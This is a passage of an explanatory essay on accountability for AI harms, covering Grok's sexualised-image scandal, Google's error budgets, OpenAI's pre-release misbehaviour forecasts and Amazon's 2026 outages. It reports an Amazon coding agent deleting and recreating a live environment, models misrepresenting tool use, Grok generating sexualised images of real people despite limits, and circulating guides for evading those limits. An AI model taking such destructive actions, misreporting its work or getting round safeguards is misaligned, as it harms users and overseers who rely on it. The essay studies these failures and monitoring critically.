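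With a sample that large, chance could shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, since a stricter one that excluded some swimwear would remove an unknown number of images. The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and each represents about 230 in the full set, which gives a total of about 23,000. Chance alone could put the number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

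These counts are based on what a picture shows, so they don't establish whether the person in it had agreed. CCDH's total would include a bikini picture that someone requested of himself, as Musk did. But all three counts cover only what Grok's account posted publicly on X and leave out images that people made privately in the Grok app. CCDH is also in a long dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Times, which had no such dispute with Musk, obtained its data separately, and its deliberately cautious figure is still close to two million.

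### The company's limits and its defence

On 8 January X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, though critics said the company was now charging for abuse. On 14 January X announced that it no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and Conger and colleagues found that the Grok app and website still let users make sexual content in private. The company had promised to block such pictures in the app only where they were illegal, and the Post found that users in the United States could still make them.

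Later checks kept finding gaps in Grok's limits. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), and instructions for evading the limits were circulating openly. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These checks show that the limits sometimes fail, but they can't show how much abuse the limits prevented.

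Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH's category was much wider than nudity, so its estimate doesn't directly contradict him. Musk also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets round this, the company fixes the bug at once. That explanation fits the evasion guides of June better than the events of January, when requests as plain as "put her in a bikini" worked, as SpaceDaily reported. The company deliberately allows nudity of imaginary adults. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes Musk saying in March 2026 that Grok's image tool may show whatever an R-rated film may.

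xAI blames users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images, while facing suits that blamed the company, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. In November it called such images "abhorrent", said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and called for their prosecution. People who ask for illegal images are responsible for asking, but xAI chose how Grok would respond, and other large AI companies had placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people.

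### Investigations and lawsuits by December 2026

Eleven months later, neither the British nor the European investigation had produced a decision on the images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January and concluded in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. That left only X, the unit whose staff had given the warnings, under investigation by Ofcom. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties over illegal content and has made no findings so far. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

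The European Union's case deals more directly with the launch. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether, before deploying Grok's functions, X had assessed their risks and sent the Commission a report on them. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Act mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 concerned other matters, including the site's blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US government now supports X's challenge to the fine.

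Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, temporarily banning Grok in January 2026. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April that investigations in California, Canada and Brazil were still open. That month, Musk ignored a summons from French prosecutors, who wanted to ask about allegations including complicity in distributing child abuse material.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI under consumer protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes Virginia's argument that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to bring users to a lagging product. The state cites as evidence Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words like "teenage" need not mean underage. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the surrender of any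 profits. At that rate 100,000 violations would cost $250 million, so the total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation.

By August, SpaceX had set aside $354 million for probable litigation losses. That sum also covers privacy and patent disputes (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*), so the cost of the images alone remains unknown.

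### What joint responsibility could have changed

If xAI's image team had shared responsibility with X's safety staff for what Grok posted on X, someone at xAI would have had to answer for those posts. X's staff would have known whom to warn, and that person would have had a reason to listen. Remedies were available. X restricted the tool to paying users eight days after Musk's bikini picture and blocked the worst requests on its own site six days after that. An image team that was responsible for the posts might have done both before the December launch.

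Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour in public, so luck would not have distorted a penalty the way it does when incidents are rare. Outsiders counted the images with AI classifiers, and the company could have done the same during an A/B test.

But joint responsibility means sharing a loss, and it isn't clear that the company suffered one. X's head of product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. Worldwide downloads of Grok in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same days of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. Some of that increase may have come from Grok's new model or from curiosity about the news. Still, an engineer who had blocked the images in December would have been working against the usage figure that the chief executive kept bringing up in meetings. Ashley St. Clair, a writer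 who was a target of the images and is in a custody dispute with Musk, says he often messaged xAI's engineers to ask for changes to Grok. Docking those engineers' pay afterwards would have punished them for doing what they thought their employer wanted.

Holmstrom's remedy for shared blame needs an administrator who can impose a penalty on the whole team. At xAI that would have been Musk, who had set the target and was celebrating the result. A board could in principle hold a chief executive to account, but according to SpaceX's prospectus, Musk would control the election of its directors. Joint responsibility could have worked here only if it had included Musk, or if X's safety staff had been able to block a launch without being overruled by him. xAI responded to the scandal by advertising new safety jobs, including one to build systems that detect abuse and protect children. The job descriptions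 that Siddiqui and colleagues quote don't mention any power to stop a release.

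## Google's error budget: one number that binds those who ship and those who keep the service running

X's safety staff could warn people about Grok, but they couldn't stop a launch. Google lets the engineers who keep its online services running stop launches, on terms that developers accept in advance. Ben Treynor Sloss, the Google vice president who coined the term site reliability engineering, told Murphy in *In Conversation* that operations staff in the industry often respond to the conflict between speed and stability by giving developers long checklists to complete before a launch. Google uses an error budget instead.

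### How the budget works

Product managers set a service level objective, the share of requests that the service should handle correctly. The error budget is the difference between that target and 100%. The target depends on what users expect, what they pay and what else they could use. After buying YouTube in 2006, for example, Google gave it a lower target than its business software because YouTube was still changing quickly. A monitoring system, which Google calls a "neutral third party", counts the failures. Developers may release what they like while some of the budget is left, and releases stop when it runs out.

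*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to a made-up game service with a target of 99.9%. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, up to 1,000 of them may fail. Once failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security patches and fixes for the most urgent faults. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget (here, 200 failed requests), the team must write a postmortem, which is a review of what happened and why. The postmortem must include at least one fix that takes priority over all other work.

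At that volume, a release that breaks every request for an hour causes about 1,500 failures and exceeds the budget by itself. Even if the service then runs perfectly, the bad hour stays in the four-week window and blocks releases for nearly a month. If the team had tried the release on 1% of traffic first, the same fault would have caused about 15 failures. The budget therefore gives teams a reason to launch cautiously without being ordered to.

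Sloss's rule is that reliability engineers measure and enforce the error budget but don't judge how well developers have tested a release. Sloss was surprised that developers began to police each other. Several small teams often work on one service, and a developer with a launch due next week doesn't want somebody else's badly tested feature to use up the budget. That developer asks the manager they share to insist on more testing.

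This arrangement avoids part of the free-riding problem that Holmstrom described, because the teams don't divide the penalty. If ten teams share a service, a halt stops all of each team's releases, not a tenth of them. The incentive is still uneven, since a team that has just launched its main feature loses less from a halt than one about to launch.

### Other people's outages and the power to overrule

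A network failure or a broken data centre also uses up the budget, even if the developers had nothing to do with it. Google justifies this by saying that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up. Thurgood's policy halts releases whatever the cause. If the team's own bug caused the overrun, it must work on reliability during the halt. If a company-wide network problem caused it, the team may keep building features but can't release them yet.

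Counting every outage against the same budget avoids arguments about fault before releases are halted. It also gives developers a reason to build services that keep working when something else breaks. The drawback is that a careful team may miss a launch date because of an outage it couldn't have prevented.

Thurgood writes that the policy is "not intended to serve as a punishment" and that it gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability when the data show they need to. This is partly right, because an engineer who wants to spend a month repairing old faults would otherwise have to justify the features that didn't get built. But the budget changes developers' behaviour only because they dislike losing a month of releases, so in practice it works much like a penalty.

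Under Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or its consequences. At Google, according to Sloss, a few disputes went up to senior management and eventually the chief executive. Management always backed the reliability engineers, and people stopped appealing. A team that has trouble launching can also loosen the target, which Google accepts as a way to allow more innovation. But Sloss told Murphy that developers can't change their minds about a target once they have missed it.

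Google has also published a softer version of the rule. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, imagine a service with a 99.9% target that fails half its requests for an hour because another team released a bad update. The outage uses 70% of the 30-day budget and routine errors use another 50%, so the service exceeds its budget. Thurgood's policy would stop releases, but Tipton and Bramley's lets them continue if the engineers have found the cause and don't expect it to recur, because the policy "errs on the side of development velocity". This avoids a pointless delay, but it brings back the judgment that Sloss wanted to remove, because somebody has to decide, while developers are waiting to release, whether the fault is likely to recur.

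### Running what you build, and reviews without blame

Amazon tried to reduce the conflict by giving both jobs to the same people. Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, told Gray in *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* in 2006 that each service had one team, which designed, built and operated it. Under this rule, which Vogels put as "You build it, you run it", developers who ship a fault have to deal with it themselves. Vogels said this had greatly improved the quality of the services and brought developers into daily contact with customers, but he gave no figures.

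The rule is the opposite of Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that isn't. It suits outages because a failing service sets off alarms and may wake the developer at night, whereas no alarm goes off when a chatbot gives somebody dangerous advice. Amazon still had outages in 2026 despite the rule, and slowed its releases afterwards.

Google uses a milder form of the same pressure. It limits operational work to half of its reliability engineers' time. Sloss (2017) explains in *Tenets of SRE* that any excess goes back to the developers, who may have to join the on-call rota. Reliability engineers are also free to change teams, and Sloss warns developers that if their system is miserable to run, the engineers will leave and the developers will have to run it themselves.

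After a serious incident, Google expects a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes in the system instead of people to blame. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, including any loss of data, visible downtime above a set level and a release that an engineer had to reverse. The reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. At an all-staff meeting in 2014, one engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer had reversed it immediately, and colleagues responded with two small cash bonuses and applause from thousands of people.

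Blameless reviews fit well with an error budget. Releases halt when failures exceed the budget, so the team faces a consequence without anyone having to identify a culprit, and the people involved can describe their mistakes more freely. But blameless reviews assume good faith, which is sometimes wrong, for instance when a manager knowingly launches despite a clear warning. Aviation's "just culture" makes an exception for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

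### Whether teams obey the number

There is little hard evidence that error budgets prevent outages. Sloss says they have worked extremely well and that launch freezes are very rare. Freezes could be rare because developers have become careful or because the targets are generous. Google is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages but publishes no supporting figures. A comparison of similar teams with and without these rules would be much more convincing.

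Surveys show more about how many companies use the method than about what it achieves. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports on a survey of 572 professionals for Google and the publisher O'Reilly. About 46% used service level objectives. Among those, 73% responded to a missed target with internal, non-disciplinary action, a category that could range from a meeting to a halt to releases. Only 12% reviewed their targets after overspending an error budget.

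GitLab, which makes software for developers, publishes its rules and exceptions in *Engineering Error Budgets*. Its 99.95% target allows 20 minutes of failure every 28 days, and product managers are generally responsible for staying within it. When a group exceeds its budget, new features become secondary to reliability. Further restrictions are possible only after three months in a row over budget, and even then they aren't automatic. A group can also get a temporary exception to pursue "a significant business goal" if this doesn't directly affect the site's reliability and both a product director and a senior infrastructure manager approve. The handbook lists one group with a target of 99.79%, or about 85 minutes. GitLab's policy is much more lenient than Thurgood's, but anyone can see who has an exception, why, and when it is due for review.

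A team can sometimes ignore the halt responsibly. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, used up a month's error budget when a faulty change slowed one of its services for 20 minutes. Its engineers wanted to keep working on the new feature behind the change, so they moved the feature to separate servers that no customer used. The company kept shipping but removed most of the risk to customers, which the budget was meant to limit. Honeycomb's *Shipping on a Spent Error Budget* concludes that there is no simple rule for what to do after a missed target.

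Practitioners told Mustin, in *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, that product teams at other companies often gave their targets low priority or ignored them. This was common at less mature companies and at start-ups where shipping too slowly threatened the business. It is a bad sign for AI developers, whose leaders often talk about competition in similar terms, because a launch halt is most likely to fail where the pressure to launch is strongest.

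### One harmful reply in a million

Suppose an AI developer allowed one seriously harmful reply per million conversations and stopped releases if the rate was higher. Google's monitor can count every failed request automatically, but a person or software has to judge a conversation to find a harmful reply. At exactly that limit, an audit of 100,000 conversations would find 0.1 harmful replies on average, so most audits would find none. An audit could easily find none even if the rate were ten times as high.

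To be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, the company needs a sample large enough that a product at the limit would have only a 5% chance of showing no harm. At a rate of p, the chance of finding no harm in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, so a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million conversations with no harmful reply. Reading them at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours, a year's work for about 50 people.

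| True rate of harmful replies | Chance that an audit of 100,000 finds none | Chance that an audit of 3 million finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per million (ten times the limit) | 37% | almost zero |
| 1 per million (the limit) | 90% | 5% |
| 1 per 2 million | 95% | 22% |
| 1 per 10 million | 99% | 74% |

A product with half the permitted rate of harmful replies would still fail the larger audit 78% of the time. The company could allow a few harmful replies in the sample, but then it would have to review even more conversations to be equally confident.

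An AI classifier could do most of the reading. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, people would have to check about 3,000 of the 3 million, which is manageable. Missed cases are the bigger problem. A classifier that catches only half the harmful replies doubles the necessary sample to 6 million, and the company can't estimate how many it misses unless people also read conversations it didn't flag.

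A halt is also a weak deterrent against rare harm. In the invented launch described earlier, the team loses 10 from a month's delay, which cuts the chance of a serious incident from 8% to 3%. If the penalty for an incident is a month without releases, which also loses the team 10, the delay saves only 0.5 on average, so the team ships. A halt works better against ordinary outages because they are common and often easy to prevent. If the team loses 0.3 from one more day of testing, and that day cuts the chance of a month's halt from 20% to 10%, the testing saves 1 on average and is worth doing.

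Error budgets would suit AI harms that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as Grok's sexualised images. If X had allowed one sexualised image in every 1,000, the budget for the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days would have been 4,400. At the rate of sexualised images the New York Times estimated, Grok would have used that up in about half an hour. But a halt on new releases would have left the image tool running. When the harm comes from a version that users already have, the company must withdraw or restrict it, and an error budget would have to require this explicitly.

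### Harms that don't fit in a budget

Google's engineers don't think every failure belongs in a budget. Sloss argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Google gives the example of a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures, which engineers should fix quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they should consider taking down the whole service. In a later article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Google's reliability engineers wrote that some of the company's products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses such as privacy breaches.

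The error budget also raises a moral problem. Sloss says a team should ideally use its whole budget to launch features quickly. That makes sense for failed page loads, which users can retry, but no company should accept a set number of suicides in order to launch faster.

A budget of zero is hard to apply, because releases stop only after the first person is harmed, and a company that could not risk any failure would never release anything. The USENIX article therefore recommends looking for hazards in advance, with a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then ask how each control in the system could fail, including whether it could receive false information.

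An outage at Google shows why the information matters. In 2021 a program that trims unused computing quotas received figures that greatly understated a critical service's usage and, working as designed, scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage. An error budget for AI harm could fail in the same way if the classifier missed most harmful replies, because the figures would look excellent and releases would continue.

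A monitor also counts only the failures someone has defined. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a budget based on its existing tests would have missed the problem with HH. xAI (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to anticipate everything the public will do with its models. Having people read random conversations without a checklist would partly help, but they would rarely see an uncommon problem.

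AI releases also lack a neutral monitor. A server error needs no interpretation, but people can disagree about whether a reply encouraged a delusion. The company that makes this judgment also wants to release the product. xAI (2025) points out that social networks learn of new kinds of abuse from users' reports, and that such reports work less well when people use AI in private.

### What AI developers measure instead

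No AI developer appears to have published an error budget for harmful replies. Companies do use service level objectives for AI systems, but these don't always cover the content of replies. In an example from Bloomberg slides by Griffith (2025), a language model service has a target of 99.9%, and a request counts as successful if it doesn't return a server error. A reply that encourages someone to stop taking medication would therefore count as successful.

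OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the closest equivalent. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. An AI grader then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use, and OpenAI uses the results to forecast how common each will be. After the release, it measures real conversations the same way. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

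Some forecasts were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers think most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers may be able to fix.

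OpenAI could base an error budget on these measurements, at least for common misbehaviour. The method can't measure misbehaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI says a million conversations would probably not reveal a failure that happens once in ten million. The study also left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's own model did the grading, so the monitor wasn't neutral. Outsiders could run a rougher version with public data. Forecasts from a public collection of chats were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI says the results have informed its launch decisions, but it hasn't announced a rate at which it would stop a release.

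The numerical limits developers have set usually apply to tests before release. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a 2025 rule under which xAI's models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and calls such limits "near-meaningless". *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a launch gate for an application built on a language model. The gate requires a safety pass rate of at least 95%, which the paper treats as close to zero tolerance. These tests use requests chosen to cause trouble, so a 5% failure rate doesn't mean 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. But meeting either limit wouldn't show that a product causes serious harm less than once in a million conversations.

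METR's comparison of published policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that AI companies mostly base their thresholds for the most severe risks on what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes converting these thresholds into a common limit on expected harm, which would determine who may use a model. In its cyberattack example, the expected harm from public access to the most advanced models exceeded the limit as of June 2026, while that from internal-only use was clearly below it. Access for vetted customers could also be acceptable if independent auditors confirmed that the safeguards worked well enough. The figures are illustrative, and the paper recommends replacing its assumptions with historical data and audited measurements.

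## Amazon's 2026 outages: targets for using AI tools, then slower releases

Unlike an error budget, which slows developers down once too much has broken, Amazon's target for AI coding tools was meant to speed them up. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use the tools every week. In March 2026, after several outages in its online shop, it slowed changes to its most important retail systems for 90 days. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much the tools contributed to the outages. Because the failed software ran a shop rather than a chatbot, the damage quickly showed up as lost orders.

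### The push to use AI tools

In November 2025 two senior executives, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed a memo recommending Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Kiro can act as an agent, carrying out changes by itself. Amazon also sells it to customers, so heavy use by its own engineers helps advertise it. The company restricted engineers' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's rival tool. One employee objected that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon hadn't approved for internal use. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* reports that Amazon later gave way, while stressing that 83% of its engineers used Kiro.

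The Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* describes the 80% target and KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored employees on their use of AI. The score depended on tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, so anyone could raise it by giving the tool pointless work. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated this way, one of them after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

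Amazon had told staff that token use wouldn't count in their performance reviews. According to Fortune (2026), several employees suspected that managers tracked it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. As with xAI's usage target, people felt pressure even without a bonus.

### The December interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business what they are spending, stopped working in one region. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's February 2026 report. Engineers had let the AI tool Kiro make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another recent outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

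Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

These versions are closer than they sound. Kiro could have deleted the environment because somebody had given it, or the engineer using it, too much access. Excessive access is dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says, but a person with the same access would perhaps be less likely to fix a fault by deleting a working system, and an agent can act before anyone has read its plan. Amazon had recommended Kiro to its engineers about a month before the interruption, but made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only afterwards.

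The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that this incident had affected AWS, its cloud business. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which division was involved while accepting that there had been an incident.

### Four incidents in a week

Amazon's shop had four severe incidents in one week of March 2026. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, gives details of two:

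- On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Q, another of Amazon's AI assistants, was among the triggers.
- On 5 March shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Someone had released a change to the live system without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

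Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders in the second outage as in the first, and the reported cause was a skipped check, not an AI tool. Amazon already had a launch gate, but people could bypass it. Pressure to work fast may make engineers more likely to do so, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

Treadwell, who ran the technology behind Amazon's online store, devoted part of a regular meeting on 10 March to the outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes what the Financial Times found in two versions of the briefing. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, perhaps because it embarrassed the company or because a colleague thought it was wrong. Treadwell acknowledged in a note that Amazon hadn't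 fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, presumably the incident of 2 March, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first assertions, but it doesn't specify which ones, so the correction doesn't settle any particular point.

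Amazon's denial is narrow in two ways. It covers only AI-written code, so it doesn't rule out outages caused by an engineer typing in a change on an AI tool's advice. It also covers only about a week of outages, whereas the line deleted from the first draft concerned a pattern over several months, so the denial and the deleted line could both be correct.

Job cuts are another possible cause of the outages. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and losing people who know how old systems work could lead to outages. No public analysis separates the effect of the job cuts from that of the AI tools.

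### Ninety days of extra checks

Treadwell announced "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. The practices covered about 335 systems, including ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Two people had to review each change. Engineers had to record each change and its approval in an internal tool and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Directors and vice presidents were to audit changes to live code.

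The Financial Times had reported a different rule, that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having this requirement and denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Those denials are compatible with the reset, which applied to every change in certain systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

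Basing the rule on the system instead of the tool makes sense because engineers don't always disclose that they used AI, and a rule that slowed only AI-assisted changes would give them a reason to hide it. A faulty payment system also does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The drawback is that engineers who write their code carefully by hand have to wait too.

The reset let changes continue, unlike a release freeze under Google's error budget. An executive ordered it after a bad week, whereas a freeze begins when a system exceeds a limit that teams accepted beforehand, so teams had little chance to avoid the reset by being careful. It also applied to all 335 systems, however reliable each had been.

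If the 90 days began with the meeting, they ended around 8 June. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether it lifted the checks, extended them or made some of them permanent. Treadwell had promised more durable safeguards that would combine fixed rules with AI agents. No public figures show whether outages became rarer. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because better weeks would probably have followed a week with four severe incidents anyway.

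### Who answers for "user error"

Calling an outage user error attributes it to the engineer, which leaves out part of the explanation when the company has set a target for using the tool. Suppose 10,000 engineers each follow an AI tool's advice ten times a day, and one piece of advice in 1,000 would break something. If the engineers catch 99% of the bad advice, one damaging change still gets through every day. A particular person makes each mistake, but the company can predict roughly how many there will be. If it doubles the use of the tool without improving the checks, it should expect twice as many.

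Amazon partly accepted this in its explanation of the March incident. It said its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a "broader impact than it should have", and it updated its guidance in response. It had also added safeguards after the December interruption. There are no reports that it punished the engineers involved, and Amazon describes its internal Correction of Error reviews as a way to learn from incidents. It seems to have used the phrase "user error" mainly to defend the tool in public. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so a finding that the tool was at fault would hurt its business more than a finding that an employee had set the wrong permissions.

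Responsibility for the target itself is less clear. Treadwell had signed the memo promoting Kiro and also had to answer for the shop's availability, which is closer to joint responsibility than the arrangement at xAI. An executive who has to answer for outages has a reason to notice when a push for AI goes wrong. But Treadwell was also leading a review that might have led to criticism of that push, and someone with less at stake could have judged it more freely.

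Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May. Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." The company said a group of employees had created the leaderboard informally and it was never meant to encourage pointless use. According to the Miami Herald, Amazon switched to "normalized deployments", which count AI-assisted code that actually ships. This measure is harder to inflate than token use because the code has to reach a live system. But it still rewards releases, and unless Amazon deducts for the incidents they cause, a harmful change counts as much as a useful one.

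In October Amazon's senior engineers revised the company's guidelines on what it expects of software developers. Terkowitz (2026) published their memo to staff in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The engineers would prefer to judge people by long-term outcomes but find these "time delayed, difficult to measure, and hard to isolate from other trends". Some teams had therefore measured token use, tool adoption or the number of code changes instead. The engineers call these metrics "deeply flawed" and warn that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated, which is the kind of problem Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

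The senior engineers still defend the metrics as measures because they have so far correlated well with results, and they rely on engineers' "strong ownership" to prevent the bad effects. The correlation is likely to weaken once people use extra tokens to climb a leaderboard, and engineers will find it hard to exercise strong ownership if a manager complains that they aren't using the tool enough. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the more useful part of the guidance, which is that employees should embrace AI but also recognise when it doesn't help.

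### Whether faster coding causes more failures

Amazon's outages are too few to show whether AI coding tools make software less reliable in general. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software professionals about how they work and how often their releases fail. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% drop in release stability and a 1.5% drop in the amount of software delivered, according to the personal blog andygauge. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, found the results somewhat paradoxical because the same respondents said AI made them more productive.

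By 2025 the link between AI use and output had turned positive. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises the results as AI improving throughput but often reducing stability. Google Cloud (2025) explains that faster coding exposes weaknesses later in the process, and that more changes lead to instability where automated testing and other controls are poor. DORA doesn't appear to have published its 2026 results yet. The 2025 findings are associations in self-reported data, so they can't rule out that organisations with unstable software adopt AI more eagerly.

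A much more alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per code change, often appears alongside DORA's results. It comes from Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which uses the company's own data on 22,000 developers. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when customers worry about such problems. The figure means a change is about 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident as before, but many things besides AI can change over the same period. Faros also found that 31% more changes went live without any review, which plausibly explains at least part of the increase.

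The best evidence on the other side comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted code changes per engineer. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for general trends.

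| | Before the push | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Output doubled, but the researchers attribute an increase of only about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the changes became larger. That is a better result than KiroRank produced, perhaps because a code change has to do something before the company accepts it, while developers can raise a token count without accomplishing anything.

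The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, because there were so many more changes. Customers are affected by the total number of failures, so if a company releases twice as many changes and each is as risky as before, its customers can expect twice as many outages.

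He and colleagues also warn that counting reverts misses incidents, defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company they studied was an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and gains were small in its older code. Amazon's shop is three decades old, so its engineers may work with more of the kind of code where AI helped least.

Reviewers at AI developers are also paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes made without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes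 and 46% for the others. Because comments fell for both kinds of change, reviewers may have less time for each line, though cleaner code could explain some of the decline.

Amazon's rule of two reviewers addresses this directly, but it requires much more reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. If 89% of changes had one reviewer before this growth and every change had two after it, the company would need about seven times as many reviews, or more than four times as many per reviewer. Few people could do that without delaying releases or approving changes they had barely read, which may be why Amazon limited the rule to 335 systems and 90 days.

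## Microsoft: security in every employee's review and in executives' pay

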